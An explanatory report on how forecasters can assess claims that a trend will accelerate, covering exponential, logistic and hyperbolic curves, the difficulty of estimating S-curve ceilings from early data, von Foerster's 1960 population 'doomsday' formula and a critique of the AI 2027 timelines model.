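# How forecasters should treat the claim that a trend will accelerate

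## What it means to say a trend will accelerate

Forecasters, investors and planners often hear that a quantity that has grown steadily, or barely moved, is about to grow much faster. People have said this of computing power, world output and the abilities of AI systems. The claim is hard to assess because the data do not yet show the change. It is also ambiguous, since two people who both expect a trend to "accelerate" may have in mind numbers that differ a hundredfold. It therefore helps to define the word before asking whether the claim is true.

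People often argue that a trend will accelerate because its growth is exponential. On this view, exponential curves start slowly and then rise steeply, and the series looks flat today because it has not yet reached its "knee", the point where the curve appears to turn sharply upward.

### Why an exponential has no knee

The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on this phrase in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which argues that technological change will become so fast that it transforms human life. The book describes the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. Kurzweil thought information technology was just reaching that stage, and he marked the knee on a chart with linear axes. He also told a parable about a lake where lily pads double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 percent of the water, goes on holiday, and comes back a few weeks later to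 a covered lake and dead fish. Seven doublings are enough to cover the lake, because they multiply the pads 128-fold.

The pond's owner made a real mistake, but the lilies kept doubling every few days while he was away, just as they had before he left. If he had counted the pads on two different days, he could have calculated their growth rate and worked out when they would cover the pond, since going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes 6.6 doublings. He didn't need a theory that the trend would change.

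The point where an exponential curve appears to bend upward depends on the chart's vertical scale. An exponential can be written as x(t) = x₀·e^(gt), where x₀ is the starting level and g the growth rate. Stretching the vertical axis by a factor c gives c·x₀·e^(gt), which equals x₀·e^(g(t + ln c / g)), the same curve moved sideways. A tenfold stretch moves the curve, and its apparent bend, by 3.3 doubling times. In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2006) drew one exponential at four vertical scales, and the knee seems to sit near time 70 on the first chart and near time 7 on the last. The places where the line climbs at 45 degrees or bends most tightly also shift when the chart is printed taller, so neither gives the knee a fixed location.

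This also explains why the knee always seems to have just happened. If the vertical axis ends at the latest value, the curve passes a tenth of the chart's height 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge, whatever year the chart is drawn. The blogger amitp (2005) noticed this while reading Kurzweil, and quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's remark that a chart redrawn five years later will show the knee five years later. Kevin Kelly's Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* reproduces plots by Philip Winston in which a stretch of curve that looks vertical on one chart looks nearly flat on a chart that extends for more decades. Sam Altman makes the same observation in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that the exponential "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

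The apparent bend in an exponential curve disappears on a logarithmic vertical axis, where the curve becomes a straight line with slope g: ln x = ln x₀ + gt. So an exponential has a fixed doubling time, but no date on it is special. If a bend remains on the logarithmic chart, the growth rate itself has changed. This test works only if the time axis is linear.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded the mathematics to Kelly and moved the turn from the curve to its effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and on to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network went from 10 million to 80 million by the same doublings, and the consequences were far larger. This is a fair point, and a useful one, but it is a claim about a threshold. If a quantity starts to matter at level L, it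 gets there at time ln(L/x₀)/g, and the growth rate need not budge on the way. (Kurzweil's own figures fit: a thousandfold rise is ten doublings, or ten years at one a year.)

Modis objected that observers choose such thresholds by eye, which lets bias in. His own attempt to do better supports his objection. He tried to estimate how far above the knee a growing quantity eventually levels off. For world population, he put the knee at 28 percent of the ceiling if the population explosion began around 1950, but at 8 percent if it began in the seventeenth century, as some historians hold.

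A trend could still leave its line. When Kelly reissued his essay, a reader objected that the argument works for smooth exponentials but leaves open whether the rules that govern the process might change, and Kelly agreed. An exponential has no knee, so the shape of the curve is no reason to expect a turn, but something else could still cause one.

### Growth rates and three curves

The growth rate g of a quantity x is its proportional change per unit of time, (1/x)·dx/dt, which is the slope of the series on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, and equals ln 2 / g, or about 0.69/g. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a Princeton CITP blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, gives the examples of a bank account that earns 1 percent a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows 3 percent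 a year, which doubles in about 23.

From here on, this report uses "acceleration" to mean a rise in the growth rate, so steady exponential growth does not count. Physicists use the word more broadly, for anything that covers more ground each second than the last. Much popular writing, including Kurzweil's, also calls exponential progress "accelerating" because each year adds more than the one before. The narrower sense is better for forecasting because someone who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart has already allowed for the growing yearly additions.

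Three formulas cover most of the curves that forecasters propose.

- Exponential: x(t) = x₀·e^(gt). The growth rate is g for ever.
- Logistic, the standard S-curve: x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−rt)), where K is the ceiling. The growth rate is r·(1 − x/K), which falls from the very beginning. The curve has its inflection point, where the yearly additions peak, at half the ceiling.
- Hyperbolic, in its simplest form: x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/T). The growth rate is 1/(T − t), which rises in proportion to the level, and the formula reaches infinity at time T.

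In the table, all three curves start at 100 and initially grow at 5 percent a year, compounded continuously. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbola reaches infinity in year 20. Current growth rates are in brackets.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
| 5 | 128 (5%) | 128 (4.8%) | 133 (6.7%) |
| 10 | 165 (5%) | 162 (4.7%) | 200 (10%) |
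| 19 | 259 (5%) | 242 (4.2%) | 2,000 (100%) |
| 40 | 739 (5%) | 506 (2.7%) | no value |
| 80 | 5,460 (5%) | 904 (0.5%) | no value |

After five years, the exponential and logistic curves agree to the nearest whole number, and any noise in the data would make the hyperbola hard to distinguish from them. By year 40, the three curves are far apart.

### When each doubling takes less time than the last

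Superexponential growth is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. A modest-sounding version supposes that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes T₀, the next takes 0.9·T₀, then 0.81·T₀, and so on. The first n doublings together take

T₀·(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10·T₀·(1 − 0.9^n).

If the first doubling takes time T₀ and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 10·T₀·(1 − 0.9^n). As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so the total time stays below 10·T₀ however many doublings occur. Most of the doublings happen near the end of that period. The first ten, a thousandfold rise, take 6.5·T₀, and the first forty, a trillionfold rise, take 9.9·T₀.

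If the first doubling takes time T₀ and each later doubling is shorter than the one before by a fraction α, the curve reaches infinity after T₀/α. The hyperbola in the table is the case α = 0.5, where the doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20 years.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used the 10 percent rule for one branch of a forecast about AI. It tracked the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. The initial doubling time was 4.5 months, so the task length reaches infinity after 45 months. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, an essay by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, pointed out that this time, T₀/α, does not depend on the starting task length. A reader of the forecast had tried cutting that length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, and the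 simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely time for AI to surpass the best human coders. When titotal calculated the formula's value for 2030, after the infinity point, the result was a complex number.

The forecasters can reply, as titotal acknowledges, that they meant the curve as an approximation over a limited stretch and switched to another method once it crossed a threshold. Even so, the date depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is than the last, which hardly anyone can estimate to within a factor of two. With the same first doubling time, the curve reaches infinity in 90 months if the reduction is 5 percent and in 22.5 months if it is 20 percent. The original version of the model fixed the reduction at 10 percent, with no uncertainty.

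Shrinking doubling times do not always lead to infinity in finite time, though. If successive doublings take T₀, T₀/2, T₀/3, T₀/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date. Kurzweil's "double" exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, behaves this way. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) distinguish growth rates that rise without bound from output that becomes infinite in finite time. They note that physics rules out infinite output, and endless exponential growth as well. The date at which a formula reaches infinity is therefore best read as the latest date by which the formula must have failed. Growth could still follow one of these curves until land, energy or some other limit constrains it.

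### Four things the claim may mean

Somebody who says that a trend will accelerate may have any of four futures in mind.

A **one-time jump in level** is a quick rise by some factor, followed by a return to the old growth rate. On a logarithmic chart, the line shifts upward and then runs parallel to its earlier path. The research organisation METR, whose data Lifland and Jurkovic used, raised the possibility that a new kind of training might have given its own series a single boost, after which growth would slow again.

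One kind of acceleration is a lasting rise to a new constant growth rate, which a logarithmic chart shows as two straight lines meeting at a corner. Trammell and Korinek give the example of the Industrial Revolution, when world growth went from near zero to something over 2 percent a year. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two million years of estimated world output with a sum of exponentials. Each exponential grows at its own constant rate, and growth in the total speeds up when a faster one overtakes a slower one. Hanson's modes were hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times faster than the one before. He took this pattern as weak evidence that another mode might follow within a century.

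In one sense of acceleration, the growth rate itself keeps rising, so the trend curves upward even on a logarithmic chart. In a later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) give the example of robots that build robots, doubling their numbers in one year, tripling them in the next, and so on. Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows this way. The researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that human population had done so over the long run, growing at 0.001 percent a year, later 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists doubling times for world output since the year 0, which fall from 1,000 years to 15 for the doubling that ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years. The same history can therefore be read as a few discrete steps, as Hanson reads it, or as a smooth rise that stopped about fifty years ago, and the two readings suggest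 quite different forecasts.

On a linear scale, the early part of an S-curve steepens and people say the trend is taking off, even though its growth rate is falling the whole time. In the table, the logistic adds 5 units a year at the start and almost 14 a year around year 40, when the curve is steepest. By then its growth rate has dropped from 5 percent to 2.7 percent, and after that the yearly additions shrink too.

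Only the lasting rise and the continuing rise are acceleration in the strict sense, but people use the word for all four, and the resulting forecasts differ a good deal. The series in the table starts at 100 and grows 5 percent a year. If it doubles at once and then grows as before, it reaches 330 in year 10 and 517 in year 19. If the growth rate goes to 10 percent and stays there, it reaches 272 and 669. The hyperbola gives 200 and 2,000, and the logistic gives 162 and 242. The hyperbola's forecast is therefore only the third highest for year 10 but by far the highest for year 19. The claim that growth "will accelerate" covers all of these forecasts and most of the outcomes between them.

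### What a testable claim has to state

A claim that a trend will accelerate has to name the measure. A Princeton CITP post shows that computer chess ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. The choice of scale matters even within chess. A lead of 100 rating points means winning about 64 percent of the time, and equal steps in rating multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by equal factors, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Modis observed that Kurzweil got his double exponentials only after dividing by price, as in calculations per second per thousand dollars. The growth rate of such a ratio is the growth rate of performance plus the rate at which the price falls, so it may speed up only because the price is falling faster.

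A claim that a trend will accelerate has to give the size of the change in units somebody can measure. Kurzweil forecast that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, but nobody can measure years of progress. If the claim is about consequences, it also has to give a figure for the level the trend must reach to produce them. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same measure and doubling time, but one thought AI systems would need to handle ten-year tasks before they could replace the best human coders, and the other thought tasks of a month and a half would be enough. That difference is unrelated to acceleration, and it amounts to 6.3 doublings, or more than two years at a steady 4.5 months each.

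A claim that a trend will accelerate also needs a date and a result that would count against it, which depends on which of the four futures the speaker means. For the series growing at 5 percent, a usable claim might be that average growth over 2028 to 2030 will exceed 10 percent, and that anything under 7 percent refutes it. Somebody who expects a new constant rate should add that growth will still be near 10 percent in the three years after that, because a return to 5 percent would mean the series had only jumped. Somebody who expects the rate to keep rising is making a stronger claim, that the next doubling will take less time than the last and the one after it less time still.

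## What early data can and cannot determine

Several of these futures can fit the same early readings, so the existing data may not be enough to tell them apart. A model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters. Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, call a model structurally identifiable if unlimited, perfect data would give unique parameter values. Practical identifiability depends on the data actually available, errors included. The logistic curve is structurally identifiable, but its ceiling is usually not practically identifiable from early data.

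### Why the ceiling is so much harder to estimate than the growth rate

A logistic curve's proportional growth rate, r·(1 − x/K), falls in a straight line as the level x rises, from r at x = 0 to zero at the ceiling K. Early readings all lie near the start of this line, so a forecaster can estimate r from them fairly well but has to extend the line far beyond the data to find K. If the series has reached 5 percent of its ceiling, K is twenty times the latest reading.

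Suppose the unconstrained growth rate, r, is 10 percent a year, the ceiling is 1,000 and the series now stands at 50. Growth has slowed by a twentieth, to 9.5 percent. A forecaster who knows r exactly will calculate a ceiling of 500 if they measure current growth as 9 percent, and will find no ceiling if they measure it as 10 percent. Both errors are half a percentage point, but a growth rate calculated from two yearly readings, each typically off by 2 percent, is uncertain by almost 3 points.

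Even a longer record of 24 yearly readings, covering the whole rise from 5 to 50, may not be enough to detect the ceiling. On a logarithmic chart, the best-fitting straight line stays within about 1 percent of the true curve. With errors of 2 percent, the readings determine the average growth rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, but the bend that would reveal the ceiling is smaller than its own standard error, the typical size of a chance result.

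The algebra shows what is missing. Far below the ceiling, the logistic is almost exactly

x(t) ≈ K·e^(r(t − m)) = (K·e^(−rm))·e^(rt),

where m is the date of the midpoint, when the curve reaches half its ceiling. Early data determine r and the product K·e^(−rm), but they cannot separate K from m. If the ceiling is twice as high and the midpoint comes one doubling time later, the early curve stays where it was. With r at 10 percent, that is a delay of seven years.

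Readings near the ceiling, in turn, contain little information about early growth. Sharp and colleagues simulated data from a logistic model of coral regrowing on a reef, using 30 readings each time. Readings from early and middle dates left an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling. Readings from middle and late dates were not enough to estimate the growth rate and the starting level together.

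### How much of the curve a forecaster needs to see

Logistic curves are less useful for forecasting than their often good fits to finished histories suggest. Crozier's blog post *Forecasting s-curves is hard* shows good fits to smartphone ownership in the United States and to deaths from SARS in China in 2003. Crozier then picked an S-curve at random, added noise to points along it and refitted a logistic curve as each new point arrived. The fits were very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong in the middle stretch, with more than 40 points available. They matched the original curve only once the data began to level off.

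The test conditions were favorable because the data did come from an S-curve. Without noise, three points would have been enough to determine the curve. Crozier also gives a reason to distrust early forecasts of a ceiling even when the data has no noise, which is that they assume nobody can affect the outcome.

Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to study how the error of a fit depends on the amount and quality of the data. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, gives look-up tables of the results and a rule of thumb. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one with 90 percent confidence. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a review of the field, note that some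 researchers don't trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the curve's midpoint.

The rule is hard to apply while a trend is under way, because a forecaster needs to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the curve. Using the fitted ceiling instead makes the check circular. If the fitted ceiling is 40 percent of the true one, a series that has covered a fifth of its curve will seem to have reached the midpoint.

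Even experienced forecasters get ceilings wrong by amounts like those in the tables. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reports that his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. Critics took this as a failure of the method. Modis replied, correctly, that the miss was smaller than the error his tables allowed for, but an allowance that large also means the forecast was never very precise.

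### Why fitted ceilings tend to come out too low

Modis's forecast was too low, even though he had tried to guard against that error. He found that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, especially when the data are noisy. His remedy is to fit the data several times with different weights and keep the fit with the highest ceiling, which is usually the one that gives recent points the most weight. This relies on the forecaster to judge how high a ceiling is reasonable.

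Wagenvoort (2026), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, measured the bias using artificial logistic series with a growth rate of 0.3 a year and errors of about 10 percent on the early readings. He cut the series off at different stages and fitted a logistic curve to 50 yearly readings, repeating this 10,000 times for each stage. When the series had reached 5 percent of its true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was 40 percent of the true one, and three quarters of the fitted ceilings were below 55 percent of it. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40 percent of the curve. The estimated growth rate was close to correct throughout.

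The fits also placed the midpoint too early. At the 5 percent stage, the midpoint was ten years away, but the median fit put it seven years away. This error matches the error in the ceiling, because if K is multiplied by 0.4, the midpoint must move by ln(0.4)/0.3, or about minus three years, to leave the early curve unchanged. The resulting forecasts followed the true curve until it reached about a fifth of its ceiling, then fell below the curve.

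Wagenvoort attributes the bias to the shape of S-curves and the lack of later data. A fit with too low a ceiling can still match the early readings if its midpoint comes sooner and its growth rate is slightly higher, so many combinations of ceiling, midpoint and growth rate fit almost equally well. The bias appeared under three noise models and also with the Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve.

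The ridge explains the wide spread of the estimates better than it explains why they are usually too low. The fitting procedure may be part of the reason they are low, as Modis's remark about constraints suggests. When Wagenvoort fitted the same data by least squares on the raw levels, a common method, the median estimate of the ceiling rose to 0.7 of the true value, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. A few enormous estimates made the average far too high.

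To correct the bias, Wagenvoort uses a parametric bootstrap, which means simulating data from the fitted model to learn how the fitting method goes wrong:

1. Fit a logistic to the real series and keep the estimated growth rate and noise level, which are nearly unbiased.
2. Simulate many series with that growth rate and noise and a known ceiling. Cut them off at different stages, fit each one in the same way and record the average ratio of fitted to true ceiling at each stage.
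3. Find the stage at which the simulated fits put the midpoint as far from the last reading as the fit to the real series does.
4. Divide the real series' fitted ceiling by the ratio for that stage, then re-estimate the other parameters.

The simulations can use any ceiling because his noise model is proportional, so multiplying the ceiling and every reading by the same factor changes nothing else. In tests at the 5 percent stage, the correction brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling. The middle half of the corrected estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true ceiling.

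These tests used data that met the method's assumptions. Performance worsened when Wagenvoort doubled the noise, and real data are often noisier still. He estimated the noise in solar capacity at about five times that in his main simulations, and his electric-car series had only 15 yearly readings. He presents his corrected forecasts for both as illustrations. The correction also assumes that the series follows an S-curve with no break, which early data cannot establish.

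The bias matters for claims of acceleration because a series that rises above its fitted S-curve can seem to have sped up. Its growth rate may have been falling all along, but more slowly than the curve predicted.

### A turning point that may never come

The series discussed so far had a ceiling that was hard to find. With an epidemic, forecasters may not even know whether current conditions will produce a peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that no one can forecast the turning point precisely while the disease is still spreading.

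Their model adds confinement to a standard epidemic model. People enter confinement at one daily rate and leave it at another, and the balance between these rates determines how fast infections eventually grow. If that long-run growth rate is negative, cases peak and decline. If it is positive, growth slows and then continues exponentially at a lower rate until too few people are left to infect. The curve bends downward in both cases, so the bend alone does not show that a peak is coming.

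Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools and universities closed. It matched those data well, but gave only a 26 percent chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak. Its 95 percent forecast range ran from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth. Cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the peak does not show that the 26 percent estimate was wrong.

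They then repeated the exercise with complete, noise-free data from the model itself. They chose parameters under which confinement could not produce a peak, yet the fit still gave a 3 percent chance of one and a wide spread of possible paths. By their formula, infections in this example grow at first by about 40 percent a day and eventually by about 2 percent a day. People leave confinement at a rate of 0.7 percent a day, and lowering that rate to 0.3 percent would have been enough to turn the slowdown into a peak. The exercise shows that better case counts would not have removed the uncertainty, although someone who knew the data were perfect might have learned more from them, because the fitting method still had to estimate how noisy they were.

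A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to the Spanish case totals would have got a date for the turning point and a margin of error. The result would have looked more certain only because every logistic curve levels off. Castro and colleagues point out that such curves have no threshold between slowing an epidemic and stopping it. A logistic fit therefore rules out an outcome that had a 74 percent probability in their own model.

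A fitted curve's margin of error covers only the possibilities that its formula allows. A logistic curve's growth rate can only fall, so the margin around a logistic forecast never includes a rising growth rate, however wide it is.

### How long a steepening trend can look steady

Steepening raises the same question of noise. If a series first doubles in 7 months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the first three doublings take 7, 6.3 and 5.67 months, or about 19 months in all. By then the series has grown 8-fold. A steady exponential with a 7-month doubling time would have grown 6.5-fold, so the steepening series is 22 percent higher.

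A gap of 22 percent would be easy to see if the forecaster already knew the 7-month figure from a long record. But if that figure comes from two readings, one at each end of the first doubling, and each has a typical error of 10 percent, the estimated doubling time could easily be anything from 5.8 to 8.8 months. Steady growth at those rates would be 4.5-fold to 9.6-fold after 19 months, a range that includes both 6.5 and 8.

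A better test is to fit a straight line to all the readings on a logarithmic chart and check whether the series bends away from it. This bend is much smaller than the 22 percent gap, because the faster growth also makes the fitted line steeper. After three doublings, the line misses the curve by at most 6 percent. The last column of the table gives the error per reading at which the expected bend equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. These figures assume monthly readings with independent errors.

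| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Steepening series | Steady 7-month doubling | Error per reading at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.0 | 8-fold | 6.5-fold | 6% |
| 4 | 24.1 | 16-fold | 10.8-fold | 12% |
| 5 | 28.7 | 32-fold | 17.1-fold | 20% |
| 6 | 32.8 | 64-fold | 25.7-fold | 30% |

With errors of 6 percent, three doublings are just about enough to detect a bend in the trend. With errors of 20 percent, the forecaster needs two more doublings, or about ten more months. With errors of 30 percent, the forecaster needs three more, or about fourteen more months. Even with these minimum amounts of data, the forecaster would miss a real bend about half the time by chance.

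A bend is also much easier to detect than to measure. At the threshold, the 95 percent range for how much shorter each doubling is than the last runs from roughly zero to 20 percent. Zero means steady exponential growth, while at 20 percent the formula reaches infinity after 35 months. If the errors stay at 6 percent, it takes about six doublings to narrow the range to between 8 and 12 percent. A bend also doesn't show that the doublings will keep getting shorter, because a single rise to a new constant growth rate can look much the same over a few doublings.

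Early data can help detect only acceleration that has already begun. If someone claims that growth is steady now but will speed up in two years, forecasters should expect the same readings until then whether or not the claim is true, so more precise data cannot test it.

### What better data and outside knowledge can add

Taking readings four times as often roughly halves the uncertainty, because independent errors partly cancel. In the steepening example, weekly readings would raise the tolerable error after three doublings from 6 to about 12 percent, the same gain as waiting five months for the fourth doubling.

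More frequent readings help less with estimating a ceiling. If the forecaster with 24 yearly readings had monthly ones instead, the bend would reach about three standard errors, but the estimated ceiling could still be anywhere from 0.6 to 3 times the true value. Wagenvoort found that the number of readings mainly affects how precisely a fit estimates the growth rate and the noise, while the bias in the ceiling depends mainly on how much of the curve the data cover. Readings also often share errors. If a new counting method raises a whole year's figures, all 52 weekly readings contain the same error.

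Cutting the error in the yearly readings from 2 percent to 0.6 percent would improve the ceiling estimate as much as switching to monthly readings. But better records cannot remove all the noise, because some of it comes from the process itself. Modis points to the years during the Second World War when nobody received a Nobel prize. The record for those years is exact, but they fall far below the underlying growth curve. Recorded figures can also be revised later. When Modis updated his figures on AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, some of the old numbers had changed by up to 80 percent.

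Outside knowledge of the ceiling, K, can help far more, because the early data lack this information. Once K is known, ln(x/(K − x)) rises in a straight line with slope r, and ordinary regression gives both the growth rate and the date of the midpoint. Even a rough figure for K is useful, because an error of a factor of two moves the estimated midpoint by only one early doubling time.

Such knowledge may come from a physical limit, earlier studies or the number of possible users. Smartphone ownership, for instance, cannot exceed 100 percent of adults, though some adults will never buy one. The growth histories of other technologies can also provide it, and Wagenvoort later compiled 120 of them for this purpose. Castro and colleagues caution that a directly measured figure borrowed from elsewhere may differ from the value that makes a simple model fit, because such a model leaves out much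 of what happens in reality.

Knowing a series' ceiling is less useful for predicting whether its growth will accelerate. A series that can grow at most a thousandfold from its present level has room for about ten more doublings, and each could take less or more time than the last.

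## Curves that fit the past and steepen without limit

Some forecasters expect growth to speed up because it has already been speeding up. They fit a steepening curve to the past and extend it, and some of these curves reach infinity on a particular date. In the best-known example, the date was Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, so anyone can now compare the forecast with what happened.

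### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost the simple hyperbola, in which each doubling takes half of the time that remains. The typical estimate lay about 7 percent from the curve. The fit gave the date of infinity a margin of 5.5 years either way. The exact day was von Foerster's 115th birthday, which the Austrian newspaper article Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* takes as a hint that he was partly joking.

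The formula came from a hypothesis about growth. Crowding slows the growth of most populations, which leads to a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate and can cooperate against nature, so a larger population grows faster:

(1/N)·dN/dt = a·N^(1/k).

The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, and the data supplied K, k and the date t₀.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people at mid-year. The exponential column starts from the formula's level and growth rate in 1960. The last two columns show average yearly growth over the preceding ten years.

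| Year | Hyperbola | Exponential | UN estimate | Growth, hyperbola | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

The formula's predictions were slightly too low for about thirty years. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who says the formula beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s and diverged from the actual population around 1993. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, found that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. On the UN's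 current figures, the formula overtook the actual population around the start of that year. About 8.3 billion people were alive on the day the formula predicted an infinite population. The plain exponential would have given 7.6 billion.

The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen in the same UA.News article, and then declined as birth rates fell. The acceleration therefore ended within a few years of the paper's publication. The formula still looked accurate for three more decades because it had started a little low and a population changes slowly even after its growth rate starts to fall.

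To check their date, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years using the same equation and the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. But none of these rulers would have known to use that equation. Von Foerster and colleagues chose it in 1960, after seeing the whole data series, so the shrinking errors show only that the later data agreed with a curve chosen to fit them.

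The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian news agency APA that the model matches the data exceptionally well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, the Tiroler Tageszeitung reports. The economist Javier Birchenall attributed the error to treating a temporary demographic change as a universal law. The paper's subtitle did make the forecast conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years, and its closing pages argued for birth control to prevent that growth from continuing.

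### Later fits to population and output

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001), Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves from the hyperbola's family to population and to world output. They gave a new date of 2052, give or take ten years, for the singularity, the point where the formula reaches infinity. Some of their curves also had oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, which brings the number of parameters to seven.

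By 2001 population growth had been slowing for decades. Johansen and Sornette interpreted the slowdown as the rounding-off that any real system would show near a singularity, and concluded that the world had already entered the transition to a new regime. Their fits support the claim that population and output grew faster than exponentially for most of two millennia. But the fits can't show that the slowdown is part of the approach to a singularity, because the data would look the same if hyperbolic growth had simply ended. Their interpretation is also hard to test, because it is unclear what population figures before 2052 would count against it.

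David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) treats noise more realistically than an ordinary curve fit, which counts each miss as a separate error around a fixed path. In Roodman's model of world output, a plague or a burst of invention changes the level from which all later growth proceeds, and the growth rate tends to rise with that level. When he fitted the model to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, output was almost certain to reach infinity eventually, with a median date of 2047. Roodman did not take infinity literally, but thought it showed that the model left something out and that the world economy might be less stable than its recent steady growth suggests.

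A random model improves on a single curve by giving a range of dates. The range still depends on the assumption that growth tends to rise with output, and on the quality of the data. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), doubted both. He argued that figures for the distant past are largely guesswork, and that without them most of the evidence for acceleration comes from the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. A step up to a faster growth rate, as in Hanson's sequence of exponentials, can also explain those centuries.

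Early population figures are guesses, and errors in them can create or erase the early part of the acceleration. The 1960 formula implies about 95 million people at the time of Christ, whereas the lowest later estimates are around 170 million. If one of two population figures a thousand years apart is wrong by a factor of two, the growth rate between them is off by 0.07 percentage points a year. That is more than the formula's own growth rate at that time, which was 0.05 percent a year.

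### The AI 2027 timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic had a much shorter but better measured series. Their April 2025 model supported *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The simpler of the model's two versions extended METR's series on task length to the point where AI could replace the best human coders.

Lifland gave 45 percent probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. He gave another 45 percent to steady exponential growth and 10 percent to growth in which each doubling takes 10 percent longer. Jurkovic gave these scenarios 40, 50 and 10 percent, respectively. Both then added a speed-up to every scenario because they expected AI to help with AI research, so even the scenario they called exponential accelerated in calendar time.

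The forecast does not calculate the 10 percent figure, but it does give reasons for expecting doubling times to shorten. METR's doubling time was 3.5 months from 2024 onward, compared with 7 months for 2019 to 2025, though the recent figure rested on few readings. The step from one-month to two-month tasks also seemed smaller for people than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, the later step would take about 60 percent as long as the earlier one. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* found a guess elsewhere in *AI 2027* that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. The 10 percent figure implies roughly the same thing, so it reflected a judgement rather than a measurement.

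The recent readings also influenced the forecast twice. They were part of the argument for a steepening curve, and they helped lower the initial doubling time from the long-run 7 months to 4.5.

Companies used to wait longer between finishing a model and releasing it, and Titotal pointed out that correcting for this would make the trend look less steep. If the early models were finished well before their release dates, the same progress took longer than the chart suggests, and recent growth was slower. Lifland and Jurkovic had thought the correction would make the trend look steeper, and had used it as a further argument for steepening. The forecasters later marked that argument as mistaken.

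In the critique's most useful demonstration, titotal fitted two steepening curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 readings. The first was the forecasters' own curve, and in its best fit each doubling took 8.4 percent less time than the one before. The second was a "quadexp", whose growth rate rises steadily but never becomes infinite. The difference in fit was negligible, but by 2030 the first curve predicts tasks of infinite length and the second predicts tasks that take a few months.

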